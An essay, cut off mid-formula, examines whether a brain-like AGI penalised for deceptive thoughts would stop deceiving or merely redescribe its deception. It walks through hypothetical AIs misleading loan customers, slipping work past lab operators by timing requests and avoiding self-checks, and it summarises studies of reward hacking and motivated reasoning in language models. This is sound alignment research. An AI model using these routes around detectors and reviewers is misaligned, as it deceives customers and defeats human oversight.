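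### Evasion without a plan

Byrnes has an argument against a machine knowingly setting out to fool its own detector about its deception. In *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI* (2023), he considers whether a machine that wants people to flourish would make itself falsely believe that they were flourishing. He thinks not, because it would judge this plan by its present values. If a villain threatened to blow up the moon, someone who loved the moon wouldn't try to believe that "the moon" was a paper circle taped to the ceiling. Likewise, a machine averse to deceiving should dislike the plan "I will hide from myself that I am deceiving her", because that thought contains the concept it finds aversive.

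One reply to this argument is that humans often escape an aversive thought by redescribing the act, and they can do this without planning to. A brain-like machine drops one aversive thought after another until it reaches one that isn't aversive, without ever having to consider fooling itself.

Suppose that each time the machine considers how to sell the loan, there is a 50% chance that it thinks of leaving out the fee and calls this deceiving the customer, a 30% chance that it thinks of the honest plan, and a 20% chance that it thinks of leaving out the fee and calls this keeping it simple. The thought labeled as deception scores −5, so the machine drops it and tries again. Either of the other two thoughts can survive, so the machine ends up with the honest plan 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2), or 60%, of the time, and deceives the customer the other 40%. Raising the penalty for the plainly deceptive thought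 from 15 to 100 would not change what happens to it, because the machine already drops it.

This also shows that the condition above makes honesty look more likely than it is, because it assumes that the machine compares both plans before choosing. If the machine goes ahead with the first thought that has positive valence, a deceptive plan only has to score above zero. In the example with no risk of being caught, that means an *m* below about 0.63. The deceptive plan's scores of 4.5 with a chance of being caught and 0.5 after retraining would both be high enough, provided that the honest plan didn't come to mind first. A machine that paused to think of alternatives would do better.

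If redescribing a thought happens to keep the detector from responding, learning can turn the redescription into a habit. In *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (February 2026), Byrnes considers a reward signal that depends partly on a reading of the machine's thoughts. He grants that training ordinary language models this way is almost certainly a very bad idea, because it can teach them to hide those thoughts. But he thinks a brain-like machine avoids the most obvious form of this problem, because prediction errors, not reward, train the beliefs that the detector reads. The detector's signal changes only the reward, so nothing directly trains the machine to disguise its concept of deception.

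A week later he added a footnote that weakens this defence. Suppose the machine's beliefs already allow for two deceptive plans, one that sets off the alarm and one that doesn't. If the machine happens to try the second, it avoids the punishment and becomes more likely to do the same again. It may also reach such a plan gradually. In the example above, "I won't volunteer everything", with an *m* of 0.6, scores 0.5, which is already much better than −5. Only a small further change is needed to reach "keeping it simple", which scores 6.5.

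Byrnes still considers this far less hopeless than the case of language models, because reward can't directly create an evasive plan that the world-model doesn't already contain. That limit is less reassuring if the world-model already contains many such plans. Human language has many euphemisms for misleading people, and a machine that learned from human conversation would presumably know most of them.

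In a comment under the same essay, Byrnes conjectures that many autistic adults found some innate social reactions, such as the arousal that comes with eye contact, so overwhelming as young children that they unconsciously learned to direct their attention in ways that don't trigger them. In his account, they still understand perfectly well when someone is angry with them, but don't have the usual snap reaction. He cites no studies for this. If he is right, a person can unintentionally avoid an internal reaction for decades while still knowing the facts that would normally trigger it.

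### Should the detector keep learning?

Designers could correct the detector whenever the machine finds a description that the detector misses. In *Notes*, Byrnes explains why this may fail and why stopping these corrections may fail too, a problem he calls the visceral reaction updating dilemma. A visceral reaction here is a learned, immediate response to something as good or bad, and training it requires a source of labels.

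Suppose staff at the bank label each of the machine's sales honest or dishonest after reviewing it, and the detector learns from these labels. The longer this goes on, the more closely the detector matches the labels, including the mistaken ones. Sooner or later, the machine invents a loan so complicated that the reviewers can't tell what it costs. They label the sale honest, and the detector learns that such sales are fine. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good one once people or machines aim at it.

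The machine may also learn the wrong lesson from the labels from the start. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes doubts that "don't be misleading" is a simpler idea than "don't get caught being misleading", since following either requires keeping track of what the other person believes. He expects the machine to learn about getting caught first, because people are visibly annoyed when they catch someone misleading them. If so, there would be no initial phase of real honesty to preserve by stopping the training early.

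The designers could instead train the detector for a while and then freeze it. It would no longer absorb new mistakes from the reviewers, but the machine would keep learning about the world, and its concepts would change. It might stop thinking of sales as conversations that involve telling the truth or lying, and start thinking of a customer's beliefs as one more quantity to adjust, like the interest rate. Byrnes calls this change in concepts an ontological shift. The detector learned to respond to the old concepts, so whether it responds to the new ones is partly a matter of luck.

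*Perils* connects the two sides of the dilemma to specification gaming and goal misgeneralization, two terms from AI safety. In specification gaming, an agent's desires keep updating and come to fit the flaws in its reward. In goal misgeneralization, its desires don't update, and they lead it astray in new circumstances.

Byrnes believes that human brains partly freeze their social reactions. The predictor that detects when someone is thinking about another person learns only when a person is physically present, because only then can the innate detectors for faces and voices check it. At other times it keeps working but doesn't update. He uses this to explain why people don't gradually learn to betray absent friends. In his thought experiment, an all-powerful being offers him a small bubble tea for his spouse if he presses a button that destroys a planet of happy, peaceful aliens, and nobody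 will ever know. He would refuse, because the thought of the dead aliens hurts him immediately. If his brain updated whenever he had this thought and no alien appeared before him in pain, it could learn that the thought was a false alarm, much as a person might learn to close their eyes to the spider.

But freezing a reaction also preserves its errors. Byrnes says that if the mere idea of a spider sets off intense fear, the brain may have no way to correct that fear by registering that garden spiders are harmless. The fear can persist through thousands of encounters and may need carefully designed exposure therapy. Scott Alexander calls such a fixed reaction a trapped prior. A blind spot could presumably last in the same way. If the phrase "keeping it simple" has never made the salesman uneasy, freezing his reaction would leave him permanently comfortable with it.

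A reader of *Perils* objected that being physically around people is a poor way to learn sympathy for them. For most of history, almost nobody objected to slavery, though many people lived alongside slaves and saw them suffer every day. Byrnes could answer that slave owners saw slaves as less than people, or as unimportant, so their sympathy failed in ways he had described. That would explain the indifference, but it would also mean that a detector can miss suffering in plain view for centuries.

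In the *Notes*, Byrnes says that both sides of the dilemma feel unacceptable to him, and that he used to keep ruling out each approach because of one side or the other. He now leans towards letting reactions keep updating, which is more or less how people already live. He hopes that a capable machine would use foresight to protect the values it already had. He also prefers a machine that mostly thinks and gives advice, since this would delay some of the changes that new technology brings. It wouldn't delay every change, because thinking hard about philosophy can change an agent's concepts even if the world stays the same.

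He also corrects his earlier idea that freezing reactions tends to make an agent kinder. He now says that freezing by itself produces things like phobias and risk aversion. Kindness depends on the reward responding to the right thing, which in the case of the aliens is the belief that they are happy. For the salesman, the equivalent might be his belief about whether the customer understands what the loan will cost. He can still hold that belief after he changes the word for what he is doing. He could persuade himself that she does understand, but he could check this by asking her, which wouldn't settle what counts as "misleading".

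## Would a brain-like AGI stop deceiving, or stop thinking of it as deception?

Suppose a bank puts a brain-like AGI to work selling loans, with an aversion detector for deception inside it. After a few months the machine no longer has thoughts like "I am deceiving her". It may have become honest, or it may still be leaving out the fee and calling this something else. Nobody has built such a machine, so for now we can only argue about which is more likely. The argument that it would just change the name has four premises:

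1. The aversion attaches to a representation of the act, and not to the act itself.
2. The agent has learned some influence over how it represents what it does.
3. Redescribing an act often costs the agent less than giving up what the act would get it.
4. Nothing reliably corrects the detector when it misses a redescribed act.

If all of these are true, a machine that learns from reward should drift towards descriptions that its detector misses, and go on deceiving people. This is only a tendency, and we can't tell from the argument how strong it is. A machine could satisfy every premise and still be honest most of the time if honest plans come to mind first or work just as well.

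### Detecting the plan instead of the word

The aversion almost certainly attaches to a representation, since a mechanism inside the machine has nothing else to respond to. Even so, the best objection is that designers can choose a representation that a deceiver can't do without. The salesman can drop the word "misleading", but if his plan works because the customer thinks the loan is cheap, he probably has to represent both her belief and his desire for her to have it.

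Thormann (2026), in *Defining Strategic Deception*, proposes defining strategic deception by AI in terms of internal states of this kind. He uses generalized versions of belief and desire, which he thinks are less controversial to attribute to machines than the human versions. A detector built on such a definition might look for "she believes something false, and I want her to". Both the belief and the desire would still be there if the AI called its pitch "keeping it simple".

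This objection works well against simple relabelling, provided the designers can find those states inside a world-model the machine has learned for itself. It works less well if the machine can get the same result without thinking about anyone's beliefs. Suppose it has compared ten thousand sales and found that customers sign more often when the call lasts less than six minutes. It shortens its calls, starting by leaving out the fee. Its plan involves only call length and signatures, but the customer still signs with the same false belief about the cost. It is debatable whether this is deception, since the machine isn't aiming at the false belief, but it is no better for the customer.

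### How far an agent can choose its descriptions

Prediction errors limit what a brain-like agent can believe about the loan much more than they limit what it can call its own conduct. This weakens the obvious objection to the second premise, which is that prediction errors keep the agent from believing whatever it likes.

Byrnes made a better objection in the comments on the essay *Deep Deceptiveness* (Soares, 2023). Another reader had argued that an AGI would deceive itself, sincerely judging itself honest and helpful while the meanings of those words gradually changed. Byrnes replied that this isn't inevitable, because an agent that explicitly wants not to deceive anyone will also want to keep that desire, and to keep it pointed at the same things in the world.

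A vegetarian who cares about animals may be annoyed with herself when she notices that she has begun to count chicken stock as vegetarian, and she may stop. She wants to avoid harming chickens, and the word "vegetarian" is useful to her only as long as it helps her do that. A machine with a similar attitude to honesty would treat a convenient change in the meaning of "deceive" as a problem to fix.

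The objection succeeds if the machine has such a desire, but the designers in the example have only punished it for certain thoughts. The machine can flinch at the thought "I am deceiving her" without caring what "deceiving" means or whether the customer knows about the fee. The second premise therefore holds unless punishment can produce a real desire to be honest, which Byrnes and his critics went on to debate.

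### What honesty costs

As the earlier numerical example showed, the machine will redescribe its deception rather than stop when the gain from deceiving is larger than the remaining penalty, the effort of redescribing and the expected loss from being caught combined. One objection is that this gain is often small, because many customers would take the loan even if they knew about the fee. A machine that sells only to them has no reason to hide it.

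Designers could try to make this true everywhere, which Soares describes as one of two ways to solve the problem. They would build an AI that could never further any of its goals by deceiving, so it could ask itself "should I deceive the operators?" as hard as it liked and the correct answer would always be no. He doesn't say how to do this, and it looks difficult, because an agent that depends on people's cooperation will sometimes get more of it by misleading them. *Thoughts On (Solving) Deep Deception* (2023), a follow-up essay by another writer, gives the example of an AI that has a harmless task but may still save time by making its actions look ordinary, because people then won't stop to review them.

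Another objection is that redescription makes deception less effective. Suppose the salesman persuades himself that he told the customer everything. When she calls in the second year to ask about a charge she has never heard of, he won't have an answer ready. Deceivers do better if they remember what the other person doesn't know, so a machine that distorts its beliefs about its customers will sell fewer loans.

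But the salesman doesn't have to go that far. He can remember that she hasn't heard about the fee and change only what he calls keeping it from her, so he can still predict her phone call. The objection gives a capable machine a reason not to falsify facts it will need later, but much less reason to avoid a euphemism. The third premise is therefore quite strong where honesty means giving up a lot, but weak in the many cases where it doesn't.

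### Correction from outside

The fourth premise is only that nothing *reliably* corrects the detector. Customers do complain, and reviewers catch some deceptive sales. The best objection is that correction can work well if it follows the outcome closely enough.

*Thoughts On (Solving) Deep Deception* recounts a case from computer science that supports this. In 2000, Charles Ofria was studying the evolution of simulated organisms and wanted to limit how fast they replicated. After each mutation he paused the simulation, measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment, and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognize the test environment, stop replicating there, and start again once they were out. When he made the test harder to recognize, they evolved to speed up at random, so some of them passed by luck. He finally solved the problem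 by replacing the separate test with tracking in the main simulation, where he eliminated any organism that began to replicate faster than its ancestors.

Ofria succeeded because he could continuously count what he cared about in every organism. False beliefs are harder to count. Thormann points out that skilled deception may look exactly like honesty from the outside, so reviewers who watch only the machine's behavior will miss some of it, and the machine may learn only to avoid getting caught. The objection therefore works for particular, checkable facts. For example, a bank could ask every customer what she expects to pay in the second year, but it couldn't check every belief the machine might affect.

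### Why punishment discourages the check

The machine might also correct itself by checking whether each plan misleads anyone. In another comment under *Deep Deceptiveness*, Byrnes remarked that punishment discourages this check too, because if deception is aversive, then thinking about whether a plan might be deceptive is also somewhat aversive. An engineer who avoids looking for flaws in her own widget has the same problem.

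Suppose the thought "I am deceiving her" has a value of −15 for the machine. The question "Am I deceiving her?" brings that thought to mind at a third of its full strength, which contributes −5. If curiosity adds 2, the question's total value is −3, and the machine tends to drop it. Doubling the punishment lowers the total to −10 + 2, or −8. The figures are invented, but they illustrate how a harsher punishment could make the machine less likely to find out what it is doing. The question is also unpleasant when the answer is no, so the machine may stop checking its honest plans too.

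If a detector reads a machine's thoughts and punishes it only when it concludes that it is deceiving someone, the machine can avoid the punishment by not asking whether it is. A hot stove doesn't create this incentive. It will burn a child whether or not she has checked that it's on, so she has good reason to check.

Byrnes considers this a general weakness of reinforcement learning in brains. He thinks that, other things being equal, brains are better at pursuing rewards than at avoiding punishments, because it is pleasant to think about how to get a reward but not about how to avoid a punishment. He doubts that anyone could remove the weakness without losing something essential to intelligence. But he doesn't regard it as fatal, since people sometimes learn to recognize that they are avoiding a question and to ask it anyway.

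Some anxious people do the opposite and repeatedly ask themselves whether they have lied, even when they plainly haven't. Byrnes would presumably attribute this to involuntary attention, as he does with the parent who can't stop imagining accidents. A severe punishment might therefore produce a machine that never checks its plans or one that can hardly stop checking them.

### A blocked thought and a way around it

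So far, the machine has had a motive to avoid a thought. Soares describes how a machine could end up deceiving people without that motive.

In his story, an AI sends lists of experiments to a laboratory staffed by people. Its developers have trained it against deception, and it has internal mechanisms that shut down any thought that leads toward it. While preparing an unusually long list, the AI checks what could go wrong and notices that longer lists have led to longer delays. If the trend continues, there is more than a 1% chance that the laboratory will be out of action for 200 years. The delays occur because people are reading the long lists and deciding whether to throw them away. The AI doesn't realize this, partly because its training has kept the rejected lists out of its memory, and partly because those mechanisms also block thoughts about people reviewing its work.

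The AI tries to work out which instructions cause delays. It finds that unfamiliar ones do, and that this has something to do with the operators. Then its thinking stalls, because the next step would be a forbidden thought. A part of the AI that deals with stalled work tries a method that has helped with other problems, which is to translate the situation into an abstract network of points and weighted links and search it for a path to the goal. Some of the points stand for operators, and the weights stand for how carefully each operator tends to check. The search finds that the AI can reach its goal by waiting for a particular weekday and sending about a dozen short requests first.

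This would get the long list past the operators with less scrutiny, without the AI ever having thought about deceiving them. The mechanisms that block deceptive thoughts would not respond, because they have never been applied to networks. Extending them to networks might make the AI worse at strategy games and at routing traffic, which it also represents as networks.

The story illustrates Soares's argument that an AI deceives people because doing so would in fact help it reach its goals, not because its thoughts have some special deceptive property. A general problem-solver is good at finding and using facts like that. Training can make it avoid particular thoughts without much harm to its work, but training it never to look at a problem in a new way would severely damage its ability to solve problems. He concludes that an immature AI may seem easy to make honest, but that we can infer little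 from this about how it will behave once it has learned more general ways of thinking.

One of his footnotes has a simpler example. An AI might decide that it isn't clever enough for a task and write a second AI to do it. If it doesn't copy its own block on deceptive thoughts into the second AI, that AI may deceive people. Leaving something out of a program isn't obviously deceptive, so nothing stops the first AI from doing it.

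Soares calls the laboratory story fanciful and unlikely. He says the real vulnerability would be different, but that any set of mental tools powerful enough for hard scientific work will combine in some way its designers don't want. The other solution he mentions is to make sure that the AI's habits of thought never combine this way. He doesn't think this is impossible, but says it would require understanding the AI's mind much more deeply than people who propose simply punishing deception seem to expect. His general claim is plausible but hard to test, because he doesn't say how often such combinations would occur, and ruling out one particular route wouldn't refute it.

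Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, who commented on a draft, asked why the AI would get around the block by translating its problem into a network instead of doing something more mundane. Soares thought this was a fair question and left it open. Redescribing the act with a familiar euphemism seems a good candidate. Whether that would work depends on how much the block covers. Soares's AI can't think about people reviewing its work, so it has to use concepts far from its usual ones. A block on the thought "I am deceiving her" would be easier to get around.

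### How the two routes differ

Two drivers avoid the same street on their way to the same place. One had a bad accident there, feels sick when he gets near it, and turns off early to feel better. The other has a navigation system that shows the street as closed and routes him around it. If the first driver got over his fear, he would have no reason to turn off early, but the second driver's detour doesn't depend on fear.

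The salesman is like the first driver, since relief reinforces his milder phrase. Soares's AI is like the second, since its reward comes from finding a way to send the list. It treats thoughts that fail to finish like any other fault that holds up its work, and it doesn't need to find any thought unpleasant to do this.

If the designers switched off the detector, deception would still benefit the AI in both cases. A machine that had been avoiding an unpleasant thought would no longer need the milder phrase, and might think "I am deceiving her" and carry on. Soares's AI would no longer need the network. Making the punishment harsher increases the relief that a milder phrase brings, so it can strengthen avoidance. But if the AI already can't complete a thought, a stronger block doesn't stop that thought any more thoroughly.

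Avoidance also takes less intelligence than Soares's route. Even rats jump over a barrier to get away from a light. Soares's route requires general problem-solving methods, so he expects the trouble to appear as an AI matures.

The two can also occur together. A brain-like machine may come across a milder description by chance and keep it for the relief it brings. If it is also capable enough to investigate why it keeps dropping certain plans, it could take Soares's route on purpose. The AI in his story comes close to this at the end. It translates its solution back into ordinary terms and finds that every step makes sense, so a lack of knowledge can't explain why its first attempt stalled. It then starts to investigate why it cannot think certain thoughts.

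An agent can even mislead people without any relevant thinking, as Ofria's organisms did. *Thoughts On (Solving) Deep Deception* suggests that something similar could happen with an AI that is used for a long time. If the AI tries different approaches and keeps what works, it can come to deceive people through trial and error rather than planning, and an overseer who searched its thoughts for a plan to deceive would find none.

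### Would a wish to be honest survive reflection?

Byrnes replied to Soares that the AI in the story was bound to fail because it applied all its intelligence to the laboratory work and none to being honest. He asked readers to imagine that it also wanted, just as strongly, to be honest and helpful, and that it endorsed this desire on reflection. It would then use its ingenuity to search for subtle ways its plans might mislead people, and would be pleased to find one in time. It would see the weekday trick as a defect in the plan.

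Another reader illustrated this with people who run a business and refuse to break certain rules. Someone suggests turning their problem into a network, letting a computer search it, and hiring contractors to carry out whatever plan it finds, so that nobody in the business would be doing anything wrong. A colleague who cares about the rules asks whether this is just a way of getting around them, and wants to check the plan first. She doesn't need a special detector for networks, because she is thinking about what the contractors will do.

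*Thoughts On (Solving) Deep Deception* makes a related point. An AI that only lacks deceptive thoughts may be able to see that people are being misled but never consider whether they are. If one of its goals is not to deceive them, whether it notices depends mostly on how capable it is, so greater intelligence would make it more honest.

Byrnes said that punishing deceptive thoughts might or might not create such a desire. He compared it with ice cream, which almost everyone finds rewarding. Some people are happy to love it, while others regard their love of it as an urge they have to fight. He doesn't know how to make a reward produce one attitude rather than the other.

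One critic in the comments was more pessimistic. He thought that punishment would give the AI a set of flinches, tied to whatever simple signs of deception its designers had managed to detect. The AI would have to notice these flinches, investigate them, and work out what they were about before they could become a considered desire to be honest. By then it would have other goals, and would find the flinches getting in the way. He expected it to treat them as obstacles and not as a guide to what it should value, as people sometimes do. For example, someone who was carsick after eating mushrooms and now feels queasy at the sight of them doesn't conclude that eating mushrooms is wrong, and is more likely to try to get over the queasiness.

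Byrnes saw no reason why honesty should always lose. Wanting to be honest makes it harder to finish the laboratory work, but wanting to finish the work also makes it harder to be honest. Each desire gives the AI some reason to be rid of the other, and which one wins may depend on which is stronger or came first. He also argued that two competing desires can be stable. Suppose an agent divides 10 hours between goals *A* and *B*, and wants to maximize

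log A + log B,

where *A* and *B* are the hours it gives to each. This is the same as maximizing their product. Five hours each gives 25, while nine hours and one hour gives only 9. Dropping either goal altogether would be the worst thing it could do, so it has no wish to lose either. An agent that maximized 2*A* + *B*, however, would spend all 10 hours on *A*.

The example proves that an agent can keep two conflicting goals, but it doesn't show that training would produce such an agent. It is also less comforting than it looks, because an agent that balances honesty against its work will give up a little honesty to get a lot of work done, as the salesman may already do.

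The critic replied that "Invent this machine" names a definite target, whereas "Don't deceive people" rules out a huge and irregular range of behaviour, and he thought simple punishments would be unlikely to teach exactly that range. A third participant objected that AI systems have learned to write poetry, which also lacks a good definition. The critic answered that it hardly matters if a system counts some rather prosaic text as a poem, but similar mistakes about deception matter a great deal, because an able machine pursuing some other goal may find a plan that falls just outside its idea of deception. He also responded to the point that people do learn to be honest, saying that people start with innate biases that help them and still deceive one another quite often.

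The critic has the stronger case on whether punishment alone would work. Byrnes himself called it a poor plan that he felt odd defending. He also thought it plausible that rewards are more likely than punishments to lead to desires that an agent endorses, partly because punishment makes the agent reluctant to think about the subject. He suspects that most people's strongest desires about what to desire come from social instincts. If so, a child scolded for lying may come to value honesty because she also wants her parents to admire her, and a machine without such instincts would have less reason to come to value it.

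But the critic's claim that flinches rarely last after reflection is also an intuition, and neither side offered experiments. The human case doesn't settle the question, because some people give up a childhood taboo once they think about it and others come to believe in it.

Even a desire the agent endorses may not be enough to prevent deception if the agent only wants to think of itself as honest. The salesman can satisfy that desire by using a milder phrase for what he does. Byrnes's reply depends on a desire that makes the agent look for ways it might be misleading people.

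### Would it see through its own excuses?

In *[Valence series] 3. Valence & Beliefs*, Byrnes predicts that a future AGI will have motivated reasoning to some extent. Byrnes thinks people probably evolved self-serving beliefs partly to be more persuasive, but that the problem is more fundamental. If persuasion were the only reason, designers could leave this feature out.

Byrnes argues that if an AI can apply its full intelligence and motivation to its own thinking, for example by choosing what to read and which questions to pursue, then what it wants will affect what it learns, so it will be open to motivated reasoning. If it cannot, as he said of GPT-4, he finds it hard to believe that it will ever do innovative science as well as people do. One could dispute this second claim, but it doesn't matter here, because a brain-like AGI can direct its own thinking by definition.

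Byrnes also suspects that this may not matter much. He expects a sufficiently intelligent AGI to see that accurate beliefs are useful, and to learn habits that correct for its biases. He suggests, half joking, that it would sign itself up for the Center for Applied Rationality's reasoning workshops, or invent something better.

This argument is convincing for most of the machine's beliefs. A machine that designs widgets loses something whenever one fails, so it should learn to look for flaws, just as people learn to check whether they have packed an umbrella. But it learns this habit because being wrong has bad consequences. A machine that leaves out the fee needs accurate beliefs about whether the customer will sign, whether she will complain, and whether a reviewer will notice, but not about whether "misleading" is the correct word. Being right about that brings a punishment and may lose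 it a sale. If it chooses its habits by what they get it, it could become very good at correcting motivated reasoning about widgets without correcting this belief.

A machine that has asked itself "do I believe this only because I want to?" in thousands of engineering problems would probably, at first, ask the same about a sales pitch out of habit, before working out whether the answer will suit it. But the question hurts when it is about deceiving a customer and not when it is about a hinge, so a learning system can learn to stop asking it in the cases that hurt.

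A capable machine also has to predict what other people will call its conduct. To foresee a complaint or a lawsuit, it must know that the customer, her lawyer and a judge would all say "misleading". It therefore keeps an accurate idea of how other people use the word, whatever it calls the pitch. If the detector responds to the thought "she would call this misleading", the milder phrase won't bring much relief. But the machine could also think that she would be mistaken, as people often do when they expect criticism.

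Neither reply shows that the machine would examine its own excuses when doing so would lose it a sale. It would do so more dependably if it wanted to know the truth about its conduct as an end in itself. Byrnes says that almost everyone would like to have accurate beliefs, and an AGI might come to want this too. But he and his critic couldn't agree on how to produce a very similar desire. A machine with only a sales target and a flinch could easily have no reason to check what "keeping it simple" was hiding, even if it was clever enough to see it.

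## Evidence from trained language models

Researchers have trained language models to misbehave, then examined the models' written reasons and internal activity. Nobody can yet run the experiment with the bank's loan-selling machine, but these studies bear on parts of the argument about brain-like AGI. However, language models learn differently from brains. In Byrnes's account, prediction errors train an agent's concepts, and reward trains what it does with them. A language model first learns to predict text, and developers then usually adjust the same network with rewards or example answers. This later training can change the model's concepts as well as its choices.

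Many models also write a chain of thought, which is reasoning that comes before the answer. If a model writes "I am deceiving her", we have no good reason to assume the thought is unpleasant for it. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, point out that researchers disagree about what drives language models have, if any. Someone watching an animal can usually assume that it wants to eat, flee, fight or mate. Without similar assumptions about a model, we can observe that it avoids a description but can't tell whether it does so for relief.

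### Excuses for breaking a rule

In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) studied what a model writes when its training has rewarded one kind of conduct and its instructions then require the opposite. They used Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small model from 2024, and three sets of questions. One set contained 300 harmful requests, and the model earned more reward the more fully it complied. Another offered a choice between a safe option and a gamble, and the third a choice between a reward now and a larger one later. They trained a separate model to prefer each option in these two choices, which made five tasks in all.

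For each training question, the model generated 16 responses, each with its reasoning. Training then made responses like the best-scoring one more likely and those like the worst-scoring one less likely. Howe and Carroll repeated this for ten rounds. They penalized badly formatted responses but did not reward or penalize the content of the model's reasoning.

They then tested the models on about 60 new questions per task. Each prompt included a "constitution", a list of principles that opposed the training. For example, they told the model trained to comply with harmful requests to consider the user's intent and the possible risks. As training went on, the models broke the principles more often and increasingly argued that their answers were consistent with them. One model argued that writing a racist essay would be good for society because the anger it caused would raise awareness of racism.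 Another was told to choose the greatest long-term benefit but took the immediate reward, explaining, "I may not even need it in a year".

To measure this, Howe and Carroll had a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, read the principles, the question and the reasoning, and score the reasoning from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). The average score rose over training. One of the researchers also scored 50 examples by hand. He and the model gave the same score in 27 cases and were within one point in 46. When they split the scale into two categories, Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) was 0.80 or 0.86, depending on where they split it.

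The judge and the human rater could share a bias, though. Both could see when the reasoning was heading towards a forbidden answer, and may have marked it as motivated partly for that reason. Howe and Carroll also ran each experiment only once, so they report no error bars. For the four choice tasks, the main prompt asked the model what it thought the right answer was before it went through the principles, which invites it to defend that answer. When a stricter prompt told the models only to follow the principles, they did so more often. Motivated reasoning usually still increased, but less smoothly.

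In the paired tasks, a model trained to play safe gave reasons to play safe under principles that favoured risk, and a model trained to gamble gave reasons to gamble under principles that favoured safety. The excuses therefore depended on the trained behaviour rather than the subject, much as the volunteers in Kunda's review favoured whichever trait they had heard praised. But this doesn't establish that the models wanted anything. A model that has learned to give one answer, and has to discuss principles that favour another, may write an excuse simply because such text usually connects the two.

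Nothing in the experiment punished the thought "I am breaking the rule", but the excuses appeared anyway, so something that looks like rationalization can occur without a painful thought. Removing the aversion detector from the bank's machine might therefore not remove the excuses. A reward for closing sales and an instruction to be honest might be enough to produce them.

Howe and Carroll distinguish motivated reasoning from unfaithful reasoning, in which the written text does not reflect how the model reached its answer. A salesman who has misled a customer might sincerely convince himself that he was "keeping it simple" and tell his manager so. His reasoning is then motivated, but his report of it is faithful. If he instead weighs the matter fairly, concludes that he misled the customer, and tells his manager something else, his report is unfaithful. Even if a developer made a model's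 written reasoning perfectly faithful, it could therefore still contain excuses. Howe and Carroll found that such excuses could persuade a small model acting as a monitor, but rarely a more capable one.

### Before the reasoning is written

Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, looked inside models for signs of rationalization. They asked each model a multiple-choice question twice, once without a hint and once with a hint favouring one answer. If the model chose B without the hint but C when the hint favoured C, they called its reasoning motivated. If it chose C both times, they called it aligned, and if it stuck to B, resistant. We usually can't make this comparison with people, such as by finding out what the salesman would have said about the same fee if he had earned no commission.

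One study tested three small models (Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-4B) on four sets of questions, covering exam subjects, science, algebra and common sense. The models were given a hint, which was either an expert's opinion, an answer the model appeared to have given already, or a label in the question's formatting. They changed their answers most often when they seemed to have answered already and had to explain why. They changed their answers least often in algebra and more often on common-sense questions.

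The researchers then trained probes, which are classifiers that take a network's internal numerical activity as input. When the hint was the expert's opinion or the formatting label, they left out responses whose reasoning mentioned it. Before the model wrote any reasoning, a probe could predict to some extent whether the hint would change its answer. Given one motivated case and one other case, the probe scored the motivated one higher 65% to 82% of the time, depending on the model, the questions and the hint, compared with 50% for guessing.

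When they only had to tell motivated cases from aligned ones, these early probes did about as well as GPT-5-nano, a small model that read the whole chain of thought. Probes applied at the end of the reasoning did better than GPT-5-nano, clearly for Qwen and Gemma and by a smaller margin for Llama.

This is what we would expect if a model settled on an answer first and then wrote a defence of it, as people who rationalize do. But the probe's early result might reflect uncertainty rather than a decision, because a model that knows little about a question is more likely to follow any hint. Mirtaheri and Belkin say they don't yet know which features their probes rely on, or whether those features cause the behaviour.

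Calling every changed answer "motivated" is also questionable. Someone who is unsure about a question and hears that an expert favours C may be right to switch to C. In that case, the only fault is an explanation that doesn't mention the expert. Studies of motivated reasoning in people face a similar problem.

Probes could be used to predict which answer the hint had favoured with more than 86% accuracy for Qwen and Gemma at the end of the reasoning, even though the reasoning had not mentioned the hint. In one example with Qwen, accuracy was 99% at the start of the reasoning, fell almost to the 25% expected from guessing, and rose to 95% near the end. So a model may still represent something that its chain of thought leaves out. However, it could represent the hint without representing "I am choosing C because of the hint".

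Developers could turn a probe into something like an aversion detector by penalizing the model whenever the probe responds. Training models with lie detectors has produced honesty under some conditions and evasion under others. Howe and Carroll share Byrnes's worry that training on a model's reasoning can teach it to disguise that reasoning. In September 2026, OpenAI said it keeps the chain of thought from automated graders. That removes one incentive for disguise, but the excuses in Howe and Carroll's experiment developed without it.

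### The same conduct under another description

In the experiments so far, the models themselves described what they were doing. Researchers have also trained models on the same conduct paired with different descriptions of it.

This work began with a worry about the side effects of teaching a model bad conduct. A model that learns one narrow kind sometimes starts to behave badly in general, which researchers call emergent misalignment. For example, a model trained only to write insecure code may praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice. Reward hacking, where a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, may have similar side effects. In a typical case, the model writes a program that passes its tests without solving the problem.

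In November 2025, Anthropic reported on inoculation prompting, a technique that adds a statement to the training prompts to make bad conduct seem acceptable, such as a statement that reward hacking is allowed. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic found this substantially reduced emergent misalignment in its own reinforcement learning. Describing the conduct as permitted changed what else the model learned from it. Similarly, a child who takes a biscuit with her father's permission has not learned to steal, although she does the same thing as a child who takes one behind his back.

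Two other studies from October 2025 examined the technique in more detail. In one, *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on programming answers that all cheated by passing only the test shown in the question. For one version of the model, the training prompts asked for this kind of cheating. When tested without that request, this version cheated less and solved more problems than one trained on the same answers with ordinary prompts. Unrelated training instructions, such as not to write in a particular programming language, worked much worse, so simply making the training and test prompts differ wasn't enough.

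Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code. Training with a prompt that described the model's code as often containing a subtle error greatly reduced emergent misalignment, in which the model becomes malicious more generally. A placebo prompt with very similar wording, but no mention of errors, did not. The inoculated models still wrote insecure code when the prompt was removed.

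Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt works by "explaining away" the apparent malice in the training data. Some invented numbers show how this could work. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an assistant is malicious, and that a malicious assistant writes insecure code 80% of the time. A well-meaning one does so only 2% of the time if nobody asks, but 80% of the time if the user needs examples for a class. After seeing insecure code that nobody asked for, the probability that the assistant is malicious is

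(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.02),

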